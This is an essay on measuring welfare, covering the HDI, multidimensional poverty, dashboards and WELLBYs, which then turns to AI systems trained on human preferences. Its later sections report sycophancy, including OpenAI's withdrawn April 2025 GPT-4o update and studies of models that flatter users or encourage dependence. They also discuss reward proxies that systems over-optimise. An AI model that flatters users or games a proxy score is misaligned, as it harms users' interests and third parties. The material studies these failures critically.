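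Sen didn't want anyone to treat the HDI as a theory of welfare. In *A Decade of Human Development*, Sen (2000) warned that it would be a great mistake to concentrate too much on the HDI or any similar index. He thought utilitarians had won many arguments by getting people to ask which *one* thing matters, since happiness is a strong candidate if only one thing can count. The same question had helped national product. Sen wanted people to value several things and to argue in public about how to weigh them.

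### How the index works

Take a country with a life expectancy of 72, an education index of 0.6 and an income of $10,000 per head. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the current bounds, which are 20 and 85 years for life expectancy and $100 and $75,000 for income. We first work out how far the country has got from the lower bound to the upper one:

- Health: (72 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.80
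- Education: 0.60
- Income: (ln 10,000 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100) = 0.70

The HDI is the geometric mean of the three, which is the cube root of their product:

HDI = (0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70)<sup>1/3</sup> = 0.69.

UNDP would class this as medium human development. The education index, which we took as given, is the average of the years of schooling adults have had, divided by 15, and the years children can expect, divided by 18.

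Because the index uses the logarithm of income, an extra $1,000 adds less in a rich country than in a poor one. Income above $75,000 adds nothing, which builds in a satiation point of the kind that Stevenson and Wolfers could not find in satisfaction surveys. UNDP justifies this by treating income as a proxy for what people are able to do, not for how satisfied they are.

Before 2010, UNDP took the arithmetic mean of the three figures. Our country would get 0.70 that way, which is hardly any different. But a country with scores of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4 would get 0.70 by the old method and 0.65 by the new one. UNDP made the change so that a country could no longer fully make up for poor health or schooling with a high income.

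### The price of a year of life

Any index that combines income with life expectancy implies a rate at which one can replace the other. If life expectancy in our country fell from 72 to 71, an extra $945 of income per head would leave its HDI unchanged. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated these rates for the 2010 index. An extra year of life was worth about $9,000 per head in the richest countries, $5.51 in Liberia and $0.51 in Zimbabwe. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income per head by 52 cents and cut life expectancy by a year would therefore have raised its HDI.

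Zimbabwe's figure was so low partly because its recorded income, $176 per head, was just above the lower bound of $163 that UNDP then used. The closer one part of a geometric mean is to zero, the less the other parts can add. With today's bound of $100, the same calculation would have given nearly $4. That removes the most absurd result but leaves the general pattern, as we can see by applying the current bounds to three imaginary countries:

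| Income per head | Life expectancy | Income that offsets one year less of life, geometric mean | The same, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 55 | $70 | $107 |
| $10,000 | 72 | $945 | $1,072 |
| $60,000 | 82 | $6,634 | $6,433 |

The change to the geometric mean lowered the value of a year of life in the poorest country by about a third. In the middle country, making up for the loss of one year of adults' average schooling would take about $3,100 per head, more than three times as much as for a year of life. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the value of schooling in the new index was many times what schooling adds to people's earnings.

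In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez (2010), UNDP's head of research, replied that the HDI measures capabilities, not the value of a life. On his reading, the large sums for rich countries show only that extra income does little for capabilities there. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) pointed out that UNDP had changed the formula precisely because it disliked the old rates of substitution, so it could hardly say that the new ones didn't matter. He was right, because a minister who wants to raise her country's score has to know how much each component adds to it, whatever we call the index.

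The economist Sudhir Anand, who had advised Haq, wanted UNDP to go back to the arithmetic mean. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, argued that an extra year of life should add the same amount to the HDI wherever people live. In his example, a country scores 0.5 for health, 0.4 for schooling and zero for income. The geometric mean of these scores is zero, and it stays at zero if health improves to 0.8, although UNDP had said that the new formula would reflect such changes.

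Fleurbaey, who had developed the idea of equivalent income, defended the geometric mean in *On Human Development Indicators* (2018). He argued that an extra year of life is better for the person who lives it if she is educated and not poor, so it *should* add more to the index in a rich country. Saving lives there need not be more urgent, because we can give priority to countries with low scores. Suppose that the poorest country in the table has an education index of 0.3 and the richest 0.9. Another year of life then adds 0.0036 to the poor country's HDI and 0.0050 to the rich country's. These are rises of 0.9 and 0.5 per cent, so the year matters more in the poor country if we judge by proportional gains.

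This answers Anand, who was comparing years of life in different countries. It doesn't answer Ravallion's complaint about trade-offs within a single country, because giving Zimbabwe priority over Italy doesn't change how much income makes up for a shorter life there. Anand's proposal to use an arithmetic mean doesn't answer it either, because a year of life would be worth about 11 per cent of income everywhere, which is still sixty times as many dollars in the richest country as in the poorest. But the dollar value shouldn't be the same everywhere, since people on $1,000 a year cannot give up $945 of it for anything.

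Ravallion preferred a formula by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which gives each of the three parts diminishing returns and then adds them up. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* (Zambrano 2017) found that Chakravarty's formula implies more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but ranks countries less sensibly, and showed how to construct an index without either fault. UNDP still uses the geometric mean.

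Crooked Timber's *It's time for the Green Human Development Index* (2020) calls the HDI a great political success but argues for abandoning it. The HDI gives governments a reason to compete on schooling and child mortality as well as growth. It can also rank every pair of countries, unlike Sen's partial rankings, but only because UNDP has chosen the weights.

### Who has the deprivations

The HDI is an average, so it doesn't show how health, schooling and income are distributed. UNDP therefore publishes a second version that lowers a country's score when they are distributed unequally. If two people have incomes of $2,000 and $8,000, their arithmetic mean is $5,000 and their geometric mean is 20 per cent lower, at $4,000, so UNDP takes 20 per cent off the income index. It does the same for health and education. In 2023 these adjustments reduced Nepal's score from 0.622 to 0.437.

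Even this version leaves out whether the people who die young are also the ones who never went to school, because the figures for each part come from different surveys. To find out, researchers need to ask the same household about everything. Sabina Alkire and James Foster devised a method for using such surveys, and UNDP has published a Multidimensional Poverty Index based on it since 2010. It works as follows:

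1. Choose a set of indicators and decide what counts as a deprivation in each. UNDP uses nutrition and child mortality for health, years of schooling and school attendance for education, and six indicators of living standards: cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and assets.
2. Give each indicator a weight. Health, education and living standards get a third each, so the first four indicators have weights of 1/6 and the other six have weights of 1/18.
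3. Add up the weights of each person's deprivations, and count her as poor if the total is at least 1/3.
4. Multiply the share of people who are poor, *H*, by the average total among the poor, *A*.

Here is a village of five people who live separately:

| Person | Deprivations | Total weight | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 0 | No |
| Second | Nutrition | 1/6 | No |
| Third | Nutrition, years of schooling | 1/3 | Yes |
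| Fourth | Nutrition, years of schooling, fuel, sanitation, water | 1/2 | Yes |
| Fifth | Nutrition, years of schooling, all six living standards | 2/3 | Yes |

Three of the five are poor, so *H* is 0.6. *A* is the average of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, which is 0.5, so the index is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the fifth person gets electricity, clean water and a toilet, she is still poor and *H* doesn't change, but *A* falls to 0.44 and the index to 0.27. If a government looked only at the number of poor people, helping her would not improve its results. It would have more reason to help the third person, who needs just one improvement to stop being poor.

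The index keeps much of what Sen wanted. It covers several parts of life, and its surveyors look at what people have and do, so a woman who is used to dirty water still counts as deprived. It also avoids the problem that Bond and Lang found in satisfaction scales, because each indicator has only two values, yes or no.

But the index measures functionings, not capabilities, so it cannot distinguish fasting from starving. This probably causes few errors in practice, because hardly anyone who could have a toilet and enough to eat goes without them. It would be a bigger problem in a rich country, where people who work short hours or live alone may have chosen to.

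Some of the indicators, such as electricity and assets, are goods rather than functionings, and a household may own a radio that a deaf member cannot hear. UNDP also treats everyone in a household alike, so if a husband eats well and his wife eats what is left, the index cannot show that her life is worse than his. Someone with a single serious deprivation, like the second villager, has no effect on the index.

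### Several indicators side by side

In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on how to measure economic performance and social progress. In their 2009 report, they argued against seeking a single replacement for national product. They used the example of a driver, who needs to know both her speed and how much petrol she has left. A dial that added the two together would be useless to her. Similarly, people may be living well now by using up the soil, savings and climate that their children will need, and no single figure can show both facts.

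The commission recommended measuring eight aspects of current well-being together: material living standards, health, education, work and other activities, political voice, social connections, the environment, and insecurity. It wanted statistical offices to ask people about their satisfaction and feelings as well as collect objective facts, so its recommendations covered both Sen's concerns and Lane's. It also asked the offices to publish enough detail for people with different values to combine the results into different indexes.

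A dashboard fits Sen's view that people should argue about the weights, but it does little to address Haq's worry about what readers do with a page of figures. It also gives no verdict when some indicators rise and others fall, so a minister can talk about the ones that rose. Sen had worked on both kinds of measure by 2009, which is consistent because a single index gets attention, while separate indicators are more useful for deciding what to do next.

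The United Nations has since moved towards the commission's approach. At the request of member states, the Secretary-General appointed a group of experts in May 2025 to recommend a limited set of indicators that go beyond gross domestic product (GDP). The group published *Counting What Counts* on 7 May 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN expert group calls for global shift beyond GDP as progress measure*, the group proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators to complement GDP rather than replace it.

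According to its disclaimer, the report presents the views of the group, which are not necessarily those of the United Nations. Member states questioned the experts on 22 June. A week later, they were still discussing the scope of their own negotiations on the subject, according to the United Nations (2026). The dashboard was still a proposal at that point, and its 31 indicators may be too many to compete with a single indicator.

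### Pricing a point of life satisfaction

A dashboard is also not much help to an official who has to choose between a bypass and a mental health clinic. For such decisions, some economists recommend counting *WELLBYs*, or wellbeing years. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on the scale from 0 to 10, for one year.

Suppose a befriending service costs £200,000 a year and raises the life satisfaction of 500 lonely people by 0.2 points for that year. It produces 100 WELLBYs at £2,000 each. If the clinic produces them at £1,000 each, the official should fund it first.

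She needs a price to compare either of them with the bypass, whose benefits are mostly in money and time. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper*, written for the British finance ministry's 2021 guidance, gives a central value of £13,000 per point. At that value, the befriending service is worth £1.3 million, or six and a half times its cost. HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* gives the full range as £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure comes from the Treasury's existing price for a year of good health. If such a year is worth £70,000, for example, and makes a difference of seven points, each point is worth £10,000. The higher figure comes from research on income and life satisfaction.

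That research can give very different prices. With the slope of 0.3 used earlier to illustrate the effect of income, someone on £30,000 gains only 0.00001 points from an extra pound, so a point would be worth £100,000 to her. When money adds less to satisfaction, it takes more money to match a gain in satisfaction from something else. If Lane was right about money, £13,000 is much too low, and officials who use it will spend too little on companionship. But people seem to want money for more than the satisfaction it brings, as the experiments on choice found, and this would lower the price.

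Supporters of the WELLBY have a good case. Many things that matter most to people, such as loneliness, depression and safety at home, have no market price, and officials who leave them out of a calculation in effect value them at zero. Measuring value by willingness to pay gives the rich more influence, whereas a point of satisfaction has the same value whoever gains it. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the current British guidance on public spending, adds that these values come from what people have experienced and not from their predictions. It notes, for instance, that unemployed people are less happy than people in work even after allowing for their lower incomes, a loss that a count of their missing wages would leave out.

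### A disability after the first year

The WELLBY takes on all the difficulties of averaging satisfaction scores, and it also brings back the problem of adaptation. Suppose that a woman loses the use of her legs. Her life satisfaction falls by 1.5 points in the first year, and after that it stays 0.3 points below where it would have been. Over ten years, ignoring the usual discount for later years, she loses

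1.5 + (9 × 0.3) = 4.2 WELLBYs,

which the Treasury's price puts at £54,600. If she had never adapted, she would have lost 15 WELLBYs, or £195,000. Is 0.3 points a year her true loss in the later years?

There is a serious argument that it is. By the second year she knows what living with the disability is like, while the rest of us only imagine it. We tend to think of the stairs she cannot climb and forget the friends, work and meals that fill most of her day. She may also have done more than lower her hopes. If she has learnt to use a wheelchair, changed jobs and taken up the cello, her life really is better than it was in the first year. Insisting that she is still 1.5 points worse off would mean telling her she is wrong about her own life, which many disabled people have reason to resent.

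Sen would answer that she still cannot walk or get into a building with steps, however good her spirits. The figure of 0.3 may also understate her loss even as she sees it. She may now mean something different by a 7, or have stopped thinking about trips she would love to take. If she would give up a third of her income to walk again, the disability matters to her far more than her ratings suggest. But if she would give up only a little, that might mean only that she had resigned herself to it.

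Both answers can be correct because they are about different losses. The rating may fairly measure how much less satisfied she is with her life, but not what she can no longer do. This distinction matters most when officials consider helping people who have already adapted. Suppose ramps and lifts would cost £5,000 a year for each person who needs them. Even if they removed the disability's whole effect on her satisfaction, they would be worth only 0.3 × £13,000, or £3,900, less than their cost, and would fail the test. In her first year they could have been worth up to £19,500. The case for providing them gets weaker as she learns to live without them, much as the case for helping Sen's disabled man disappeared when he was cheerful.

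Current British guidance doesn't require officials to accept that result. The 2026 *Green Book* keeps the WELLBY as one method among several, and warns that no single summary figure is enough to judge whether a proposal is good value. Officials must also consider benefits they cannot price, and how a proposal affects disabled people and other groups protected by equality law. A proposal may be good value even if its measured benefits are smaller than its costs.

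The *Green Book* also allows officials to make the comparison between people that Robbins ruled out. They may multiply a gain to any income group by

(median income of the country / median income of the group)<sup>1.3</sup>,

so £1,000 counts as about £2,460 if it goes to people on half the national median. They have to show the unweighted figure as well, so that ministers can see how much difference the weights make.

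In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the wellbeing guidance. Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that she referred to the 2021 document and the new *Green Book*, and announced no revision. An official appraising the ramps can therefore still value the woman's satisfaction at £13,000 a point. The official can also recommend building the ramps when their measured costs exceed their measured benefits, but will have to explain, without a formula, how much being able to enter the building matters.

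## Maximising one measure of welfare, and AI systems trained on preferences, 2019 to 2026

Unlike the official appraising the ramps, who may overrule her formula, a computer program that maximises a score has no discretion to depart from it. The program will sacrifice anything the score leaves out if that raises the score. Companies now train artificial intelligence (AI) systems partly on scores derived from people's preferences, and hundreds of millions of people use those systems. Engineers as well as economists therefore now face the practical question of whether satisfied preferences can stand in for well-being.

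### A good measure and a bad target

Suppose a town divides a budget of 100 units between two things, *a* and *b*. Its welfare is √*a* + √*b*, so each has diminishing returns. The town now spends 20 on *a* and 80 on *b*, but it measures only *a*.

| Spent on *a* | Spent on *b* | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 35 | 65 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

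As *a* rises from 20 to 50, welfare rises too, and an economist who had data only from this range would call *a* an excellent proxy. Beyond 50, further increases in *a* lower welfare. An official who maximises *a* will raise it to 100 and leave the town worse off than she found it, even though she measured *a* without error throughout. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

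In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more general result. In their model, a person's welfare rises with each of several features of the world. A machine's score depends on only some of those features and rises with each one it includes. A constraint limits which states of the world are possible, and having more of any feature uses up some of what the constraint allows. The machine maximises its score within that constraint.

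The theorem needs two conditions:

1. For every level of welfare *u*, the possible states with welfare of at least *u* form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if we change the world far enough in any direction, we reach a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*.
2. At least one feature that the score omits can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, the machine eventually pushes welfare to *u* or below, however low *u* is. This holds for every incomplete score of this kind and every method of maximising it. If the first condition fails, this outcome is no longer guaranteed.

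In the town, *b* cannot fall below zero, so welfare cannot fall below 10. The loss can be unlimited only if *b* can keep getting worse, as a debt can. For example, if welfare is −2<sup>−*a*</sup> − 2<sup>−*b*</sup>, both quantities start at 0, and each unit added to *a* is taken from *b*, then welfare starts at −2 and falls to about −8 when *a* is 3 and about −1,024 when *a* is 10.

The theorem does not show how soon the damage begins. A machine that stops early may do only good, as would an official who stopped at 50. If the town is wasting money, *a* can also rise for a while without a cut to *b*. So the result is a reason not to pursue a fixed, incomplete score without limit, but a weaker objection to an appraisal that ministers read alongside other evidence.

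A measure can fail because it is noisy, as well as because it leaves something out. If a health service tries 1,000 leaflets that all do the same amount of good, and keeps the one whose readers report the highest satisfaction, that leaflet's lead is entirely luck. The more leaflets the service tries, the more the best score will overstate the benefit.

Pursuing a measure can also change what it measures. A government that maximised life satisfaction could succeed by teaching people to expect less, deliberately producing adaptive preferences. Adding *b* to the town's accounts would fix the omission, and more readers would reduce the noise in the leaflet scores, but neither would help with a policy that works by changing how people answer.

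### How language models learn from comparisons

A language model is a program that produces text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents, and then to imitate good answers to questions. After that, many of them use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which works roughly as follows:

1. People see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
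2. A second program learns to give each answer a score, so that the preferred answers tend to score higher.
3. The developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To get from choices to scores, the developers need a theory of how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual one, in which people choose the better answer most of the time but make random errors. If answers A and B have scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the chance that someone prefers A is

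*e*<sup>β*r*<sub>A</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>β*r*<sub>A</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>β*r*<sub>B</sub></sup>).

Here β is how reliably people choose the answer with the higher score. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to never making a mistake. If β is 1 and 73 people in 100 choose A over B, the program scores A about one point above B. Some developers skip the separate score and adjust the language model directly from the choices, but they assume much the same theory.

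The score is utility in Samuelson's sense, a number that represents choices. His numbers only rank options, but the gap between two of these scores also has a definite size. It measures how consistently people choose one answer over another, not how much good that answer does them. If 99 people in 100 slightly prefer an answer with better punctuation, the gap is 4.6 points. If 60 in 100 prefer an answer that would change their lives, and the other 40 mildly prefer the alternative, the gap is only 0.4.

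These choices also fit poorly with the conditions under which Hausman and McPherson would accept preferences as evidence of welfare. Paid raters usually judge answers that somebody else will use. Users judge answers to their own questions, but often within seconds of reading them. A user who asks whether to leave her job can tell at once whether the answer is clear and pleasant, but will not know for months whether it was good advice.

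### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind its ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because of what researchers call *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

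OpenAI had simultaneously changed how the model used memory, newer data and user feedback. One change added a reward based on whether users clicked a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released it.

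OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later committed to blocking a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when users' responses looked good.

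This is the company's own account, and it does not include an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes. But whichever change did most of the damage, OpenAI withdrew the update because it came to think that people were worse off with a model they had liked. If satisfied preference were welfare, and those users' choices revealed their preferences, the update would have been an improvement.

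### Approval and the users' interests

Experiments suggest that this was not limited to one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Their 2025 preprint describes two of these in detail. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that did not automatically take their side.

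After eight rounds of conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic model were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right. They were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the model's answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would be rewarding answers that make people less willing to repair a relationship after a quarrel.

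The researchers measured what people intended to do, not what they did, and some participants may have been in the right. Part of the harm also falls on other people. If a man doesn't apologise to his sister, she may lose more than he does, but she never rated the conversation. This is an objection to counting only the user's preferences, even if they are a perfect guide to the user's own welfare.

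In a longer study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) modified an openly available language model so that they could vary how much it encouraged a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing emotion and talking about itself. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions, to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

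In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the reserved ones. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. But people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this grew over the month, though they felt less and less understood. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who talked to the reserved versions.

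Over the month, participants came to want these models more while enjoying them less. Their utility therefore rose if utility means desire and fell if it means pleasure, and their ratings from the first session would have predicted neither change. Kirk and colleagues concluded that short-term preferences of the kind developers train on systematically overestimate how much people will like the models later.

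They did not train any models on users' approval, so the experiment shows what such training would favour at first but does not show that it produces these effects. They also did not find that relationship-seeking made people's health worse. About one additional person in 23 wanted the AI more and liked it less. For a popular product, this small share of users would be a large number of people.

### How much preferences are to blame

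Several writers think that training on approval almost inevitably produces sycophancy. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve people's well-being, calls it "a predictable failure mode". *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of preference data can remove the problem, because people choosing between two answers cannot convey all their reasons, and agreement is easy for the score to pick up.

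Training can turn a slight bias in the ratings into a strong bias in the model. Suppose that half of a model's possible answers agree with the user and half do not, and that the agreeable ones score 0.2 points higher without being any better. In a common form of training, developers multiply the chance of each answer by *e*<sup>*k* × score</sup>, where *k* sets how strongly the training favours high scores, and then rescale the chances to add up to 1. When *k* is 1, the share of agreeable answers rises from 50 to 55 per cent. When *k* is 10, it rises to 88 per cent.

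It is less certain whether this happened in practice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a mechanism of this kind but acknowledges that the earlier evidence was mostly observational. Two studies from late 2026 find that preferences matter less than most people had thought.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human choices. In one, for which paid workers chose as if they had asked the questions themselves, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent. In another, with raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 per cent. In the remaining cases, the two answers were equally agreeable. The preference for agreeable answers was also often strongest where the user was right, and so where agreement was not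 flattery.

The difference between the collections counts against the claim that preference data must produce sycophancy. When the user had made an invalid moral or personal claim, voters on a public model-comparison website leaned heavily towards the more agreeable answer, while the raters from five countries leaned slightly towards the less agreeable one. So the result depends on whom developers ask, about what, and how. The researchers, who worked at Meta, which develops such models, found a larger effect when a model was given a profile of its user just before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

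Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. After learning only to imitate example answers, the models already scored at least 92 per cent as high on three measures of sycophancy as they did after training on preferences. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues therefore blame developers' choice of example answers more than users' preferences.

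This is good evidence that preference training is not the only source of sycophancy, nor usually the main one in small open models. It is weaker evidence about a commercial model whose developer keeps adjusting it to its users' ratings. Approval may also influence the earlier stages of training, since somebody had to decide which answers were good enough to imitate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth alone, a quality many people would sincerely want in an assistant, made models perform worse, by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and 11 when the user had stated a belief.

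### The case against treating preferences as basic

Better ratings would not meet the objections of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who question whether preferences are the right target at all. *AI alignment* is the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with people's values, and they describe its usual approach as a cluster of four assumptions:

1. People's behaviour is roughly what we would expect if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences.
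2. To be rational is to maximise expected utility.
3. A system serves one person well if it satisfies her preferences as fully as possible.
4. A system serves many people well if it does the same for their combined preferences.

They challenge the first assumption by pointing out that people's errors are not random. People misjudge small probabilities, and their choices change when the same options are presented differently. To infer what someone wants from what she does, we need to know what mistakes she makes, and we can't learn that from her behaviour alone. A shopper who takes apples and leaves pears may like apples and choose well, or like pears and choose as badly as possible. We dismiss the second explanation because we already know something about people.

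They also argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often while deciding, and may have no settled preference between two things they value in different ways. A student who cannot rank a career in medicine against one in music may not have a hidden score for either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems might represent such values with partial orderings, as Sen did with functionings, and learn what words like "kind" and "fair" mean to people.

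Their main proposal, which replaces the third and fourth assumptions, is that a system should follow the standards of its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. Suppose a student asks an assistant to look over an essay the night before it is due. He would enjoy praise and would probably rate it highly. A good editor would tell him that the second page contradicts the first, because pointing out such problems is an editor's job. We can know this without calculating whether he would, on balance, prefer to hear it.

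Appealing to roles works well for editors, whose duties people largely agree on. It is harder for a general assistant or an AI companion, which has no established role to copy. Stakeholders may disagree about whether a good companion should encourage a lonely man to go out, and their negotiation will then raise the same disputes about welfare that roles were meant to avoid.

### Values, capabilities and wants that a system creates

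In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism to the institutions around AI. The program that recommends posts measures a user's wish for friendship in clicks, the company measures it in daily users, and investors measure it in quarterly revenue. Each successive measure captures less of what the user wanted. They cite Sen for the point that preferences inferred from behaviour mix people's values with their impulses, addictions and responses to social pressure. For example, the data don't show whether someone puts her career before her friends because she is ambitious or because she is afraid of her boss.

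They also repeat the objection that informed preferences need a standard from outside the theory. They want *thick models of value*, which would record why a person cares about something and how it fits with the rest of her life. For example, an assistant answering a woman's questions about her health might find out that she wants energy and enjoyment rather than the longest possible life.

Edelman and colleagues admit that such models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Their objection to informed preferences also applies in part to their own proposal, because someone still has to draw the line between values that most people would recognise as legitimate and fads or addictions. They draw that line openly, which is an advantage because people can argue about it.

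Other writers start from Sen and Nussbaum. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) builds an ethics of AI on Nussbaum's central capabilities and treats them as a minimum. On this view, people's enjoyment of a system would not justify it if it undermined their practical reason.

Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) focuses on how AI can change preferences. A system may recommend, persuade and personalise while it responds to what people want, and so become very good at "satisfying wants it helps to induce". This is close to Parfit's example of the drug that gives no pleasure, except that here the supplier profits each time the want is satisfied. If a companion app makes a woman want an hour of conversation a day and then provides it, a measure of satisfied desire will record a gain every day.

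Ruan would instead ask what the app adds to the user's lasting capabilities, compared with how the user would have lived without it. This comparison sensibly counts against the app, which may leave the user less able to keep up friendships. She would also look at several dimensions of the user's life and at who gains and who loses, and would not let gains in one dimension make up for falling below a critical threshold in another. But her theory has no formula or test yet. She thinks people should settle the moral choices first, and warns against treating any single index as the complete truth.

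### Uncertain preferences, paternalism and another proxy

The computer scientist Stuart Russell offered a more careful version of the preference view in *Human Compatible* (2019). He proposed that machines should aim to satisfy people's preferences, remain uncertain what those are, and treat behaviour as evidence about them. He used "preferences" to mean what people want from their whole future lives, so a thumbs-up is only weak evidence of them.

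This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask its owner before acting. Suppose it estimates a 60 per cent chance that she wants her meetings cancelled, which would gain her 10 points, and a 40 per cent chance that she doesn't, in which case cancelling would lose her 10. Cancelling without asking has an expected gain of 2 points. If asking first loses her 1 point for the interruption, the expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 1, or 5 points. Similarly, the machine should normally let her switch it off, because her reaching for the switch is evidence that its estimate of what she wants is wrong.

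Russell's proposal answers much of the complaint about flattery. It resembles Hausman and McPherson's view that preferences are evidence of welfare, except that Russell takes them as evidence of deeper preferences. It does less to answer the complaint about adaptation. A machine that learnt perfectly what a resigned person wants would still be serving wants shaped by her resignation. If it had helped to make her resigned, it would also need a way to choose between her earlier and later wants. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, Russell listed changes in preferences among the difficulties, along with antisocial preferences and conflicts between people.

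Every substitute for preferences also risks paternalism. Robbins's remark about would-be planners applies to a company that sets the default behaviour of an assistant with 500 million weekly users, by OpenAI's April 2025 figure. If its designers decide that friendship with a machine is not real affiliation, they can make the assistant cold to everyone, including people who have thought about it and want a warm one. Kirk and colleagues found that warmth did no measurable harm to people's health, so the designers would need a reason other than health.

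*Constructive Alignment* (2026) replies that no design is neutral, because every system makes some actions easier than others and so affects what people come to want. This is true, which means a company cannot escape responsibility by claiming that it only gave users what they asked for. But the company is still not entitled to decide what people want. A model can decline to flatter, explain its disagreement and leave the decision to the user. It can also let her choose between a warmer and a more formal manner once she knows how people tend to feel about each after a month.

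Measures of capability are also subject to Goodhart's law, because a program can only maximise a number that stands for capability. If an assistant's score rose with the number of people its user *could* call, it might add strangers to her contacts. A system that maximised one of the official indices would make whatever trade-offs its formula favoured. The options a person never takes are also harder to observe than her choices, so a capability score may contain more guesswork than a preference score. But it covers parts of her life that approval leaves out.

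### Comparing the remedies

If every score is incomplete, we can still limit the damage that maximising it does. In the town, which starts with 20 units spent on *a* and 80 on *b*, four remedies work like this:

| What the town does | Final *a* | Final *b* | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises *a* alone | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Maximises √*a* + ½√*b* | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| Maximises *a*, but keeps *b* at 25 or more | 75 | 25 | 13.7 |
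| Raises *a* by 50 units and stops | 70 | 30 | 13.8 |
| Reviews its goal after every 10 units | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |

Measuring *b* too helps a lot, even though the town gives it only half the weight it deserves. The form of the index matters as much as the weights. If the town maximised 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*, it would still spend everything on *a*, because each unit spent there would add more to the total. An index protects both *a* and *b* only if it gives them diminishing returns or otherwise penalises imbalance. Even then, it doesn't protect a third thing that nobody measured. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a program that recommends posts, whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the program maximised, it eventually lowered the total across all four.

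Setting a floor requires knowing only how little of *b* is too little, not how much *b* is worth compared with *a*. This suits Nussbaum's and Ruan's thresholds, and rules about what an assistant must never do. But the town ends up exactly at its floor, so a floor set too low gives poor protection. It must also be possible to meet all the floors at once. If the town needed at least 60 units each of *a* and *b*, it would have to decide which floor to break.

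Limited optimisation is useful when nobody knows what the measure omits. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several proposals to restrict how strongly a system pursues its objective. Stopping after 50 units works here because the town still has a reasonable amount of *b*. If the town had started at *a* = 50, even one unit would have been too many, and nobody could have known this from *a* alone.

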